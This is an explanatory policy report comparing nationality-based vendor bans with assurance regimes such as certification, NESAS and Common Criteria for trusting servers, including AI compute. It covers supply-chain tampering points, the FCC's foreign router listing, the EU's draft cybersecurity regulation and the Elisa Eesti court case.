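# Vendor bans and assurance-based trust in hardware: a comparison, with its application to AI compute

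## How servers reach a data centre and where they can be tampered with

Vendor bans and assurance regimes are the two main policies that governments and large buyers use against tampered computer hardware. A vendor ban excludes a supplier because of who owns it, which state can direct it or where it manufactures, regardless of how its products perform in tests. An assurance regime admits products from any supplier based on evidence about their design, manufacture or behaviour, such as a certificate, a laboratory test, a source code review or a cryptographic check. The choice became prominent over mobile phone networks, and Germany has experience of both policies, having begun with certification and moved towards prohibition. The choice now also matters for the servers that train and run the most capable AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make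 it up) has a copy of the model.

Tampering with a server requires access to it, and many people handle a server before it is first switched on. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, an overview by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers every stage from initial design to the destruction of old equipment, and lists poor manufacturing as a risk alongside counterfeits, theft and malicious hardware. A server built around Nvidia's chips is a good example because Nvidia names many of its suppliers.

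### From chip design to finished rack

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most expensive chips in an AI server are its accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the American companies that design most of them. Designers license ready-made blocks from other firms and fit them into the layout, so those firms' staff also have access at this stage. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, describes adversaries who insert malicious logic into such blocks. A malicious addition or change to a chip, a board or firmware is called an implant, and one made in the design goes into every copy of the chip.

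A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers through patterned plates called masks. Other companies, such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, make Nvidia's wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Engineers at the fab or the mask maker handle the circuit's layout and could alter it, a route that *From bits to atoms* also lists. A designer that loses confidence in its fab has few alternatives, because a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on expertise that other firms struggle to reproduce.

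Packaging joins the bare silicon to its memory and mounts both on a base that attaches to a circuit board. Around this stage, testers separate good chips from bad, and makers often write a secret identity key into each one. Somebody with access at this stage could copy the keys, substitute a part or approve faulty chips. Faulty chips also get through by accident. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST guideline, that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests.

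An AI server's chips are connected by boards, which are flat plates of wiring. Besides the accelerators, the boards hold ordinary processors, storage controllers and a network card, which links the server to other machines and has its own processor. Most of these parts contain firmware, low-level software stored in the device that runs before and beneath the operating system. A board designer could wire in an extra component, and a supplier of board software could leave a dormant backdoor. Technicians use debug ports on the boards to diagnose faults and load firmware, and anyone who reaches an unlocked port may be able to do the same. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs with high privileges and persists when an administrator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

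The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the part of the board that comes up most often in this literature. It is a small computer that can control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to restart a machine, read its temperature and install firmware without walking to the rack, and an attacker who takes control of it can do the same. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warns that such an attacker could disable the server's start-up security checks, change data on attached disks and spread implants across the network.

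A contract manufacturer, a company that builds equipment to another company's order, assembles all this. Nvidia uses Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet, among others. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, reports that one system of Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, has nearly two million components and that 100 to 150 Taiwanese firms help to build it. According to NVIDIA (2026), more than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to the platform as a whole. At the contract manufacturer, line workers, component buyers and the technicians who load firmware all have access. They could fit a counterfeit part, add a chip or load altered firmware, and unlike a chip designer they could do it to a single batch.

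The brand on a finished server identifies only one of these parties, which may not be the one that did most of the work. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as builders of systems on the same platform. Dell and HPE are American, Lenovo is Chinese and the other three are Taiwanese, but NVIDIA designed the accelerators in all of these systems. A buyer comparing two brands may therefore be comparing machines with largely the same parts. Sales records are also a poor guide to where equipment ends up. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan.

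### Shipping, installation and updates

Final assembly can take place far from both the chip plant and the customer. Mexico, where Taiwanese manufacturers have been investing, exported $46.9 billion of enterprise servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). Carriers, warehouse staff, customs officers and resellers handle the servers on the way. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a neurotechnology survey that also covers electronics supply chains in general, describes how someone handling a device in transit could compromise it. The crude method is to swap the device for a counterfeit that looks identical. Someone with brief physical access could also overwrite the firmware or read out the device's keys without leaving obvious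 marks.

Governments require some of the stops on the route. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 accelerators to certain Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. The inspection gives one more organisation physical access to the hardware before it reaches the customer. Nvidia reports the condition but does not describe what the inspectors do.

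At the data centre, technicians mount the racks, connect each BMC to a separate management network and set its passwords. They can tamper with a server in any way a carrier could, and they have more time to do it. A careless technician can also leave a factory password in place. Some operators rent whole physical machines to customers, and Guo and Tomlinson note that this can make an attack on the server's start-up firmware feasible. Code planted there can survive a wipe of the operating system, so a later customer could inherit it.

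A server can still be tampered with after delivery, because it will need new firmware for as long as it runs. That firmware travels from its maker to the device through the update channel, which includes the maker's build computers, the secret key with which the maker signs each file, the download server, the operator's management tools and often the BMC on the receiving server. Whoever controls the build computers or the signing key could change thousands of machines at once, years after anybody inspected them. A device that accepts only signed firmware will reject a file the maker has not signed, but a signature only identifies the signer and is no evidence that the code is harmless.

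### Four threats

A compelled supplier is one that its home state can order to tamper with products or withhold support. It has more complete access than any other attacker because it already holds the designs, the signing keys and the update servers. Its good conduct so far is weak evidence of how it will behave later, because the order may come five years after the purchase. Guo and Tomlinson count nation states among the actors who target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. A state can also do these things without the supplier's help, so the other threats need separate treatment.

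An insider is a person with legitimate access at a supplier, carrier or operator who abuses it. An insider is hard to spot at a supplier nobody distrusts, because a bribed employee of a respected company in a friendly country can't be identified from the company's ownership or home state. The damage depends heavily on the insider's job, since a packer can reach only some boxes but an engineer who can sign firmware can reach every machine the company supports.

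Interdiction means intercepting equipment between factory and customer to alter it, and substitution means replacing it. In both cases the supplier may be blameless, and its product may have been sound when it left the factory. The attacker has to find out which shipment is going to which customer, but only that customer then receives altered machines, so another buyer could take apart an identical model and find nothing wrong.

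Any attacker can exploit an unintended flaw, including one who has never been near the supply chain. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and developed nine working exploits. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the American company AMI, that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. According to Cybersecurity News, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw that June to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. A server maker may buy its BMC firmware from a specialist such as AMI, which adds another company to those behind the server's brand.

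These categories are based on causes, but an investigator usually starts from symptoms. A programmer planting a backdoor has good reason to make it look like an ordinary mistake, so whoever finds the flaw may never learn whether it was an accident or an insider's work.

### Three harms

The harm an attacker causes can be classified separately from how the attacker got in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the most capable states, uses the three traditional security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The corresponding harms are theft of data, alteration of results and loss of service.

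An attacker could steal customers' data or the model itself from an AI server. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that a malicious circuit in an accelerator could leak information. It also cites the Hermes Attack, in which someone with physical access extracts an entire model, without an implant in the chip, by reading the unencrypted traffic between the accelerator and the rest of the server.

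Alteration is harder to notice because the machine keeps running. The same survey lists corrupting models and inserting backdoors into them among the things a malicious circuit could do. Even without tampering, a processor can return an incorrect result and raise no alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson trace cases of it to defective chips that factory tests miss. An implant that occasionally spoiled a calculation might therefore pass for a defective chip.

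An implant can cause loss of service by shutting a machine down at a set time or on a signal. In a large training run, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the failure of one machine can set off a cascade that halts weeks of work. A supplier can also cause loss of service without an implant, by withholding updates, spare parts or technical help, and governments can push it to do so. NVIDIA tells its investors that American export licensing will make its technical support before and after a sale "more cumbersome and less certain". This is far from a cut-off, but it shows that a supplier's home state can affect the service foreign customers receive. Withholding updates can also lead to the other harms, because known vulnerabilities stay unpatched and anyone who has read about them can try to exploit them.

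A compelled supplier can do more harm than a thief in a warehouse. Both can plant an implant that steals or alters data or disables the server, but only the supplier can also withhold updates.

### Trusting a product and trusting a supplier

Trusting a product means believing that it is sound as examined. The belief concerns a particular object, such as a board of a certain revision and firmware version, and an examiner can in principle support it with evidence from the object itself. The belief is also tied to the date of the examination, because the findings no longer fully describe the machine once the operator installs new firmware.

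Trusting a supplier means expecting that, for years, it will fix the flaws that come to light, guard its signing key, keep delivering parts, and refuse or be free of orders to do harm. The evidence for this comes from the supplier's record, its owners, its employees and the laws it is subject to, not from taking a server apart, and it supports a forecast at best. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues asks for continuous assessment of suppliers and lists of qualified manufacturers, and separately for testing and physical inspection of components for counterfeits and tampering.

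A buyer can have either kind of trust without the other. An examiner may find nothing wrong with a server, and two years later its maker may stop issuing fixes on a government's order. A well-meaning maker may ship firmware with many vulnerabilities and spend the next ten years fixing them.

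## Excluding suppliers by nationality

Vendor bans are usually based on the supplier's nationality, which is imprecise when a company's shareholders, managers and factories may be in different countries. Governments have defined it in at least four ways. They name specific companies, or they exclude companies that a particular state owns or controls, goods made in particular places, or goods with parts from particular places.

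### Four ways to define the excluded supplier

The simplest method is to name companies. Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and from contracting with companies that rely on it. The same five companies appear on the Covered List, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk and will not authorise for sale. According to the FCC (2026), the entries for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua apply only to uses such as public safety and the security of government buildings. A buyer can check a list of names quickly, but a company can try to evade it by selling through a new subsidiary. The FCC therefore extends each entry to subsidiaries and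 affiliates, and warns that its published list of them is incomplete.

A rule based on ownership or control also covers companies that officials have not yet identified. The European Commission proposed one in January 2026. According to Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, the proposal defines control as "the ability to exercise a decisive influence" on a company, directly or through other companies. A company with its executive management in a country would also count as controlled from there. But somebody has to trace shareholdings through layers of holding companies and decide how much influence is decisive.

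A rule based on where a device is made applies no matter who owns the manufacturer. The FCC's 2026 entry for consumer routers covers foreign-made devices "regardless of nationality of the producer", so it includes routers that an American company makes in Vietnam.

A rule can also apply to the origin of a product's components. The FCC's December 2025 entry for drones covers critical components from abroad as well as complete aircraft. A strict rule of this kind would leave no home networking equipment to buy, if Hively (2026) is right in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*. The European Commission's proposal also covers components, but classifies them by supplier. It would affect a European machine containing a module from an excluded company, wherever that company made the module.

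These definitions can differ widely in how they classify companies with ties to more than one country. Suppose a government wants to keep Chinese influence out of its servers and writes each kind of rule to target China.

| Rule | US-brand server assembled in China | Server from a Chinese-owned firm producing in Europe | Server from a Taiwanese assembler with Chinese plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named company | Allowed, unless the brand is on the list | Barred only if the firm or its parent is on the list | Allowed, unless the assembler is on the list |
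| Ownership or control | Allowed | Barred | Allowed, unless the Chinese subsidiary counts as the supplier |
| Place of production | Barred | Allowed | Barred if it comes from a Chinese plant |
| Origin of components | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts | Depends on its parts |

The American-brand server passes the ownership test because an American company controls the design and signs the firmware. The Chinese authorities could still order workers at the plant to tamper with the server. A rule on where servers are made removes that risk but doesn't affect later updates, which here come from the American company anyway.

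The results are reversed for the Chinese-owned firm in Europe. European inspectors can visit its factory, but its parent company in China may hold the designs and the signing key. If so, an order from Beijing could reach European customers through an update. A rule based on place of production would admit this supplier, although it is the most open to compulsion. The FCC's router entry has a similar gap, at least in principle. A Chinese-owned company that designed, developed and built its routers in Ohio would not be covered unless another entry named it.

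The Taiwanese assembler is the hardest to classify. Its owners and managers are in Taiwan, but its plants in China have to obey Chinese law. Under the European Commission's wording, a subsidiary established in China might count as a high-risk supplier even though its parent would not, and an authority would have to decide which of the two is supplying the server. A rule on place of production has to treat each plant separately, so the buyer needs to know where each server was made. Such a rule may still miss a board that was made in a Chinese plant and put into a server that the same company finishes in Mexico. A component rule would cover the board, but somebody would have to document the origin of every part.

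### The American listing of foreign-made routers

The US government has tried the place-of-production rule on a large scale. On 20 March 2026 a group of executive agencies convened by the White House determined that routers produced abroad pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and three days later the FCC added them to the Covered List. "Production" includes any major stage of making the device, including design, development, manufacture and assembly. The entry covers only new models of consumer-grade routers that customers can install at home, so it leaves out data-centre equipment. According to an FCC fact sheet, households may keep the routers they have, and shops may go on selling models that the commission has already approved. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Consumer Grade Routers to Covered List* that the entry is not confined to adversary countries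 or to companies with links to them, so a Finnish router needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does.

The agencies were worried about both dependence on foreign factories and cyberattacks. They cited Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns that the US government attributes to China, in which attackers used compromised routers to reach American infrastructure. These campaigns are fairly weak evidence for a rule based on origin. The attackers exploited vulnerabilities, which an outsider can do with any maker's product, and the agencies did not claim that a manufacturer had planted those vulnerabilities. Most routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad, so most hacked routers would be foreign-made even if origin had no effect on security. The agencies gave no figures for American-made routers for comparison.

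A manufacturer can have a router or a class of routers exempted from the listing by obtaining a conditional approval. The manufacturer applies to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security, which makes the decision. The FCC has no discretion, according to the law firm Steptoe. The applicant must disclose its ownership, including anyone who holds 5% or more of the equity, its directors' nationalities, and any foreign government influence over it. It must also list the router's components and each one's country of origin, and state where the firmware comes from and who wrote its updates. Finally, it must submit a dated plan for moving production to the United States and report on progress every quarter. An approval lasts for up to 18 months.

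The process is closer to a background check on the supplier than to an assurance regime, because the published guidance does not require a laboratory test, a source code review or other evidence of how the router behaves. The departments may, however, ask for more information.

By 8 July 2026, eleven router makers had approvals, including the American company Netgear, Amazon's subsidiary eero, Nokia of Finland, Sagemcom of France and Arcadyan of Taiwan (later FCC notice, 2026). *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Asus of Taiwan received an approval in September that runs to March 2028. TP-Link, the largest seller of wireless routers in the United States, was still waiting. Tom's Hardware's *Asus routers gain FCC's 'Conditional Approval' for sale in the US* (2026) attributes this to official doubts about TP-Link's claim that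 it has no ties to the Chinese government or military. Ownership evidently has a large effect on which makers receive approval, even though the listing covers routers regardless of who owns the maker.

The National Law Review observes that a rapid move to American manufacturing appears to be an explicit prerequisite for approval. *FCC Grants 1st Router Security Waiver Aimed At Onshoring* (Cole, 2026) reports that in November FCC staff granted the first router waiver that listed American jobs among its public benefits. A plan to hire workers in Texas may eventually reduce dependence on foreign factories, but it is not evidence that the firmware on sale today is sound. By October the government was also granting similar approvals for robots, according to *FCC Exempts Specific Routers, Robots From Covered List* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

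In security terms, the FCC's treatment of updates is the oddest part of the scheme. Its rules generally forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List, which would have left millions of existing routers without fixes. It therefore issued a waiver that allows software and firmware updates until 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Allows Limited Hardware Changes to Covered List Routers*. Further waivers let manufacturers replace memory modules and some discontinued parts until June or September 2027, as long as they do not swap an American component for a foreign one. The update waiver is sensible, because an unpatched router is an easy target. But it also lets every foreign maker keep its access to the routers already in American homes, and a compelled supplier would use that access.

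### The argument from nationality

The strength of the case for excluding suppliers by nationality lies in the threat of compulsion, and it doesn't require anyone to have found an implant. It has four premises:

1. The home state can compel the supplier to tamper with its products or withhold support.
2. The supplier could comply undetected, chiefly through later updates.
3. A replacement supplier carries less of this risk.
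4. The reduction in risk justifies the cost.

Supporters of the claim about compulsion usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The European Commission's proposal contains more general signs of the same danger. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, these include laws that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the authorities early, and a lack of effective judicial or democratic oversight. But every state can compel its companies to some extent. American export licensing, for example, already affects the support Nvidia can give foreign customers. The best reply is that secret abuse is harder where a company can challenge an order in an independent court, and that a buyer has less to fear from an ally than from a rival. This makes compulsion a matter of degree, and the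 ranking of suppliers depends on the buyer, so a Brazilian ministry might reasonably rank American and Chinese suppliers differently from a German one.

When the European Commission published its proposal, a Huawei spokesperson objected to limits "based on country of origin, rather than factual evidence and technical standards", Free Malaysia Today reported. She said they would violate the EU's principles of fairness, non-discrimination and proportionality, and its obligations under world trade rules. China's foreign ministry said Chinese companies had never endangered Europe's security.

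Huawei is right that a supplier's origin is no evidence of an implant in a particular product. But origin is evidence about who can give the supplier orders, and neither a clean test report nor a clean record has any bearing on that. If a ban rests on this argument alone, however, a supplier has no way to clear itself, and all companies from one country are treated alike however differently they are run. A fair rule would have to accept some evidence about the supplier, such as proof that people outside its home state hold the signing key and decide what goes into an update. An official could examine such an arrangement, though it might not survive real pressure on the parent company.

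Because the supplier controls updates, it could plausibly comply with a state's demands undetected, and inspection has limits. A sceptic could answer that an update leaves copies on thousands of machines, that researchers regularly take firmware apart, and that one proven case would ruin the supplier's exports. A state would hesitate to risk losing such a supplier over routine spying, particularly when the Typhoon hackers could exploit existing vulnerabilities.

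That deterrent probably works in peacetime. It is weaker if the supplier can send the altered file to a single customer, and in a war the home state may stop caring about export sales. A supplier can withhold updates openly, so the argument about loss of service doesn't depend on secrecy.

The claim that a replacement carries less risk holds for the threat of a compelled supplier, but not for unintended flaws. Two brands may share factories and parts, so a buyer who swaps a Chinese server for an American one built in the same city may change little except who signs the firmware, though that is the part that matters most against a compelled supplier. A ban can also create a new risk, because an operator with fewer possible suppliers depends more on each. Cullen International notes that the Commission counts dependence on a supplier as a non-technical risk in itself.

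Governments disagree most about the cost. Germany and Spain led the opposition to EU-level bans in May 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Germany, Spain reportedly push back on European plan to ban Chinese firms*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Their officials feared that bans would provoke Chinese retaliation and make AI infrastructure more expensive, and they wanted national governments to keep control. Connect Europe, a telecoms lobby group, warned of regulatory costs in the billions of euros. A government can respond to these concerns by excluding a supplier only where a compromise would do the most damage. The core of a mobile network, which handles every customer's connections, is a better candidate for exclusion than a router in a branch office. Because the benefit depends on what the equipment does, nobody can settle the question for all of a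 country's products at once.

If the argument works, it favours a rule based on who controls the supplier rather than where the hardware is made. A state can give orders through a company's owners and managers wherever the factory is, and updates come from whoever holds the signing key. Moving a factory does not change who controls the company, though its location still matters for implants fitted during assembly.

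### The European Commission's proposal of January 2026

The European Commission follows this reasoning closely in a draft regulation it published on 20 January 2026. The draft would replace the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which set up a voluntary certification system. The EU already had a "toolbox" from 2020 for limiting high-risk suppliers in 5G networks, but some countries had not removed those suppliers' equipment because replacing it was expensive. The draft would make removal from mobile networks compulsory and extend supply-chain rules to 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and cloud computing.

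Its central concept is non-technical risk, which covers the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier so as to disrupt a service or conceal vulnerabilities in a product. As the Commission drafted it, the procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission, or at least three member states, starts a formal risk assessment.
2. If a non-EU country presents non-technical risks that are serious and structural, the Commission designates it as a cybersecurity concern. The grounds include credible signs of malicious cyber activity by actors operating from that country, as well as the reporting laws and weak oversight that Inside Privacy describes.
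3. The Commission classifies suppliers as high-risk because of their relationship with the designated country. The test covers suppliers established there and suppliers under its ownership or control.
4. The Commission identifies "key ICT assets", meaning information and communication technology that performs sensitive functions, whose compromise could cause serious disruption or data theft, or for which operators depend on a few suppliers. For telecoms networks the draft already contains a list, which includes the 5G core.
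5. The Commission prohibits operators from using components from high-risk suppliers in those assets. Mobile operators must also remove what they have already installed, within at most 36 months of the publication of the supplier list. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later.

An operator that broke the prohibition could face a fine of up to 7% of its annual turnover. The Commission could also choose milder measures that would let an operator reduce a risk without changing suppliers, such as independent audits of technical safeguards, limits on processing data abroad, staff vetting or a requirement to use more than one supplier.

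High-risk suppliers would face other restrictions too. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package*, they could not tender to supply components for key assets without an exemption, take part in related EU funding programmes or obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate. Yet the same draft is meant to expand certification. New schemes would by default take 12 months to develop and would help businesses to demonstrate that they comply with EU law, according to *Cybersecurity Act 2*, an official summary from the European Parliament. The Commission would thus apply a vendor ban to high-risk suppliers and run an assurance regime for the rest, so a high-risk supplier could not use certification to win back trust, however well its products performed.

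### Member states drop the country designation

Designating a country was the most contentious step. In a progress report of 22 May 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, asked for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers. Several governments also questioned whether the EU had the legal power to act, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. A week later, a Chinese trade promotion body objected to the idea of non-technical risk. Its spokesperson complained that the draft tied cybersecurity risk to companies' national backgrounds, according to Xinhua's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026).

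In late November 2026 the governments reportedly gave up the designation because they feared that Beijing would retaliate. Politico broke the story, and ot.gr, a Greek business site, gives a full account. China had called the provision protectionism and promised "necessary measures" in response, and the Netherlands had urged the other governments to weigh the consequences of retaliation. Tom De Cordier, a lawyer who has advised clients on the draft, said it was hard to imagine a more political decision than declaring a foreign state a structural threat.

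The governments now want regulators to judge individual companies. According to TechCentral.ie, the EU could still ban or remove their equipment, and its assessments of each sector would consider risks from non-EU countries without singling one out. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels called the change a constructive step. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, called it unacceptable and warned that the EU might become geopolitically irrelevant if it would not even name its high-risk adversaries.

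Groothuis's objection concerns influence, but there is also a practical one. Once a country was designated, the Commission could have used the same finding to list every supplier under that country's control. Regulators will now need a separate case against each company, which takes longer and gives a newly founded or renamed company some time before anyone assesses it. In return, they can distinguish between two companies from the same country, which partly addresses Huawei's complaint. They will probably still consider nationality, because non-technical risk is defined by the influence of a foreign state, and an official assessing a company for that risk has to identify the state.

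The draft is not law as of early December 2026. The Russian-language report *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026) notes that the final text must still go through the legislative procedure. The European Parliament has an equal say with the Council, so its members could still try to restore the designation.

### The Elisa Eesti case

While the governments were negotiating, a case from Estonia raised the question of whether origin is a lawful ground for exclusion. In 2022 Elisa Eesti, an Estonian mobile operator in the Finnish Elisa group, asked the authorities for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its 2G to 5G networks. They refused because they considered the equipment high-risk and a threat to national security. The company challenged the decision, and the Tallinn administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the EU how far EU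 law limits such refusals (Case C-354/24).

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta delivered her opinion on 19 March 2026. An Advocate General proposes an answer before the judges rule, and the opinion does not bind them. Ćapeta accepted that a member state may require prior authorisation for network equipment and refuse it for reasons of national security, but said that the refusal must be proportionate and that courts must be able to review it. The state has to show a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious", as quoted in Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026). A "general suspicion" based only on the manufacturer's origin is not enough. The authorities must assess the particular equipment and its risks, and establish a clear link between those risks and the manufacturer's home state.

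Commentators drew opposite lessons from the opinion. *Justiça europeia contradiz a proposta do Regulamento da UE sobre Cibersegurança* (2026), from the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, presents it as a blow to the Commission's proposal. *Unia dokręca śrubę Huawei. Telekomy zostaną bez odszkodowań*, from the Polish telecoms site Telepolis.pl, stresses that states may exclude risky manufacturers and will rarely owe operators compensation. Each describes part of the opinion accurately. Ćapeta kept the home state in the assessment and did not require proof of tampering, which would have made a preventive ban impossible. But an authority could not rely on nationality alone; it would have to explain how the home state could use the equipment in question in that part of the network.

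The opinion creates two difficulties for the Commission's original draft. First, designating a whole country, with automatic consequences for its suppliers, looks close to the general suspicion that Ćapeta rejected, although the Commission could reply that its risk assessments supply the missing detail. Second, she wrote that the EU has no power to decide what its member states' security requires, which supports the governments that doubted the draft's legal basis. Judging companies individually fits her standard better, but press reports attribute that change to fear of retaliation rather than to her opinion.

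A later opinion in another case, Autovici, supports the same conclusion. It concerns a Lithuanian law, adopted after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, that lets the authorities exclude companies from public contracts on security grounds. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, each exclusion would need an individual assessment that is relevant to the contract and based on current information. The authorities would also have to set a duration for each exclusion and periodically review the exclusion. A standing ban on suppliers of a given nationality would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

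The Court does not appear to have ruled on Elisa Eesti by early December 2026, although Jones Day expected a judgment before the end of the year. At least one national court is waiting for the ruling. In February 2024 Romania refused to authorise Huawei's equipment for 5G networks, and Huawei sued, arguing that the government had made no objective assessment and no concrete findings about its conduct. On 1 July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended the case until the Court of Justice decides (Moise, 2026, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*).

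## Certification, testing, escrow and attestation

Suppliers who object to exclusion by nationality usually ask governments to judge their products on technical evidence instead. This evidence ranges from a laboratory's certificate to a signed message from a chip. To judge its value, a buyer has to find out what claim it supports, what was examined, who examined it and when the result goes out of date.

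### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A developer normally hires a laboratory that a national certification body has approved. The laboratory evaluates the product, and the certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The laboratory checks a product against its security target, a document about that one product, usually written by the developer. It does not try to establish whether the product is secure in general. According to the general part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), a security target starts with the assets that need protection and the threats to them, states any assumptions, and then sets out the security functions that should counter the threats. The security target for a BMC might list attackers on the management network as a threat and assume that the data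 centre's technicians are honest. The evaluation would then not cover attacks by dishonest technicians.

A protection profile is a set of requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems or mobile devices. Groups of buyers or technical experts can write one, and a developer can then claim that its security target conforms to the profile. This makes certificates easier to compare and gives developers less freedom to choose only the threats that their products handle well.

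The target of evaluation is what the laboratory examines. It may be a complete product or only part of one, and the standard gives a chip's cryptographic co-processor as an example. The standard forbids developers to present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole, but a server's brochure may still truthfully mention a certified security chip when nobody has evaluated the BMC firmware on the same board. The security target can also leave some protections to the product's surroundings, such as secure premises for generating keys, and the evaluators do not check those.

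Certificates often include an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. The level indicates how much evidence the evaluators examined, not how secure the product is. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition of the part of the standard that contains the levels. The table follows the previous edition, Common Criteria (2022).

| Level | Main evidence added at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
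|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests, user guidance, a search for publicly known vulnerabilities | Basic |
| 2 | Design information, the developer's own tests, delivery procedures | Basic |
| 3 | Wider test coverage, security controls where the product is developed | Basic |
| 4 | A more detailed design and the source code or circuit layout of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | Moderate |
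| 6 and 7 | More formal descriptions and deeper tests | High |

The attackers in the last column differ in things like expertise, time and equipment. In a vulnerability analysis, the evaluators look for weak points in the design and then try to exploit them with the means such an attacker would have. According to the standard, level 4 is probably the highest that a developer can afford to reach with an existing product line. Buyers of ordinary servers can therefore seldom expect resistance to anyone stronger than an enhanced-basic attacker, and an intelligence service is far stronger.

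An evaluation at level 1 can succeed without the developer's help. From level 2, the evaluators depend on documents that the developer supplies, and from level 3 they also examine its precautions against tampering during development. These checks make tampering harder for an insider, but they are much less useful if the developer itself is the attacker, because it writes the documents and controls the premises.

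A certificate covers a particular version of a product in a permitted configuration. Certification bodies commonly limit its validity to five years, but new firmware usually makes it out of date well before then. The developer can ask for a review of the changes, which costs less than a new evaluation, or sell the new version without a certificate.

### NESAS

The mobile industry has its own scheme, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). The GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, created it partly so that suppliers would not face different security rules in every country. NESAS combines an audit of how a supplier develops and maintains its products with tests of the products themselves. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025) describes the procedure:

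1. The supplier assesses its own development processes against the scheme's requirements and signs a claim that they conform.
2. Independent auditors read the documentation and normally visit the supplier, which must meet every requirement without exception.
3. The supplier builds a product, declares in writing that it followed the audited processes, and attaches evidence.
4. An authorised laboratory, which the supplier chooses, checks this evidence and runs standard security tests on the product.
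5. The supplier receives the laboratory's report and can pass it to network operators.

Standards bodies write the NESAS tests, and most come from 3GPP, which also writes the technical standards for mobile networks. Each type of network function has its own set of tests, so results for two suppliers' products of the same type are comparable. A data-centre operator could copy the method but could not order a NESAS evaluation of an AI server, because the scheme covers only network equipment.

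Some of the audit requirements are aimed at insiders. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022), an earlier version of those requirements, lists threats that include a rogue developer who secretly adds a vulnerability and an attacker who tampers with the tools that build the software. To counter such threats, the supplier must review all new and changed code written for the product and control every change. It must also build the software automatically from files whose history it records, and give operators a way to check that a software package is genuine.

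It is harder to establish that the supplier followed these rules for a particular product. Some other management standards require periodic surveillance audits. NESAS does not, and relies on the laboratory to look at the evidence whenever it evaluates a product. GSMA's *FS.15 v3.0* (2025) tells auditors to define acceptable evidence "as loosely as possible", so that a supplier does not need a new audit each time it changes a tool. Where no suitable evidence exists, the supplier may give reasons instead. These concessions are reasonable for a supplier acting in good faith, but a supplier compelled to alter its product could keep perfect records of its code reviews and make the altered version elsewhere.

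The GSMA acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that network equipment has no backdoors or other undocumented functions, and that NESAS cannot either.

NESAS itself produces reports, not certificates, but a national authority can add a certificate. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does so through a scheme called NESAS CCS-GI, as BSI's *Recognition as a NESAS CCS-GI evaluation facility* explains. German law accepts these certificates for critical 5G components.

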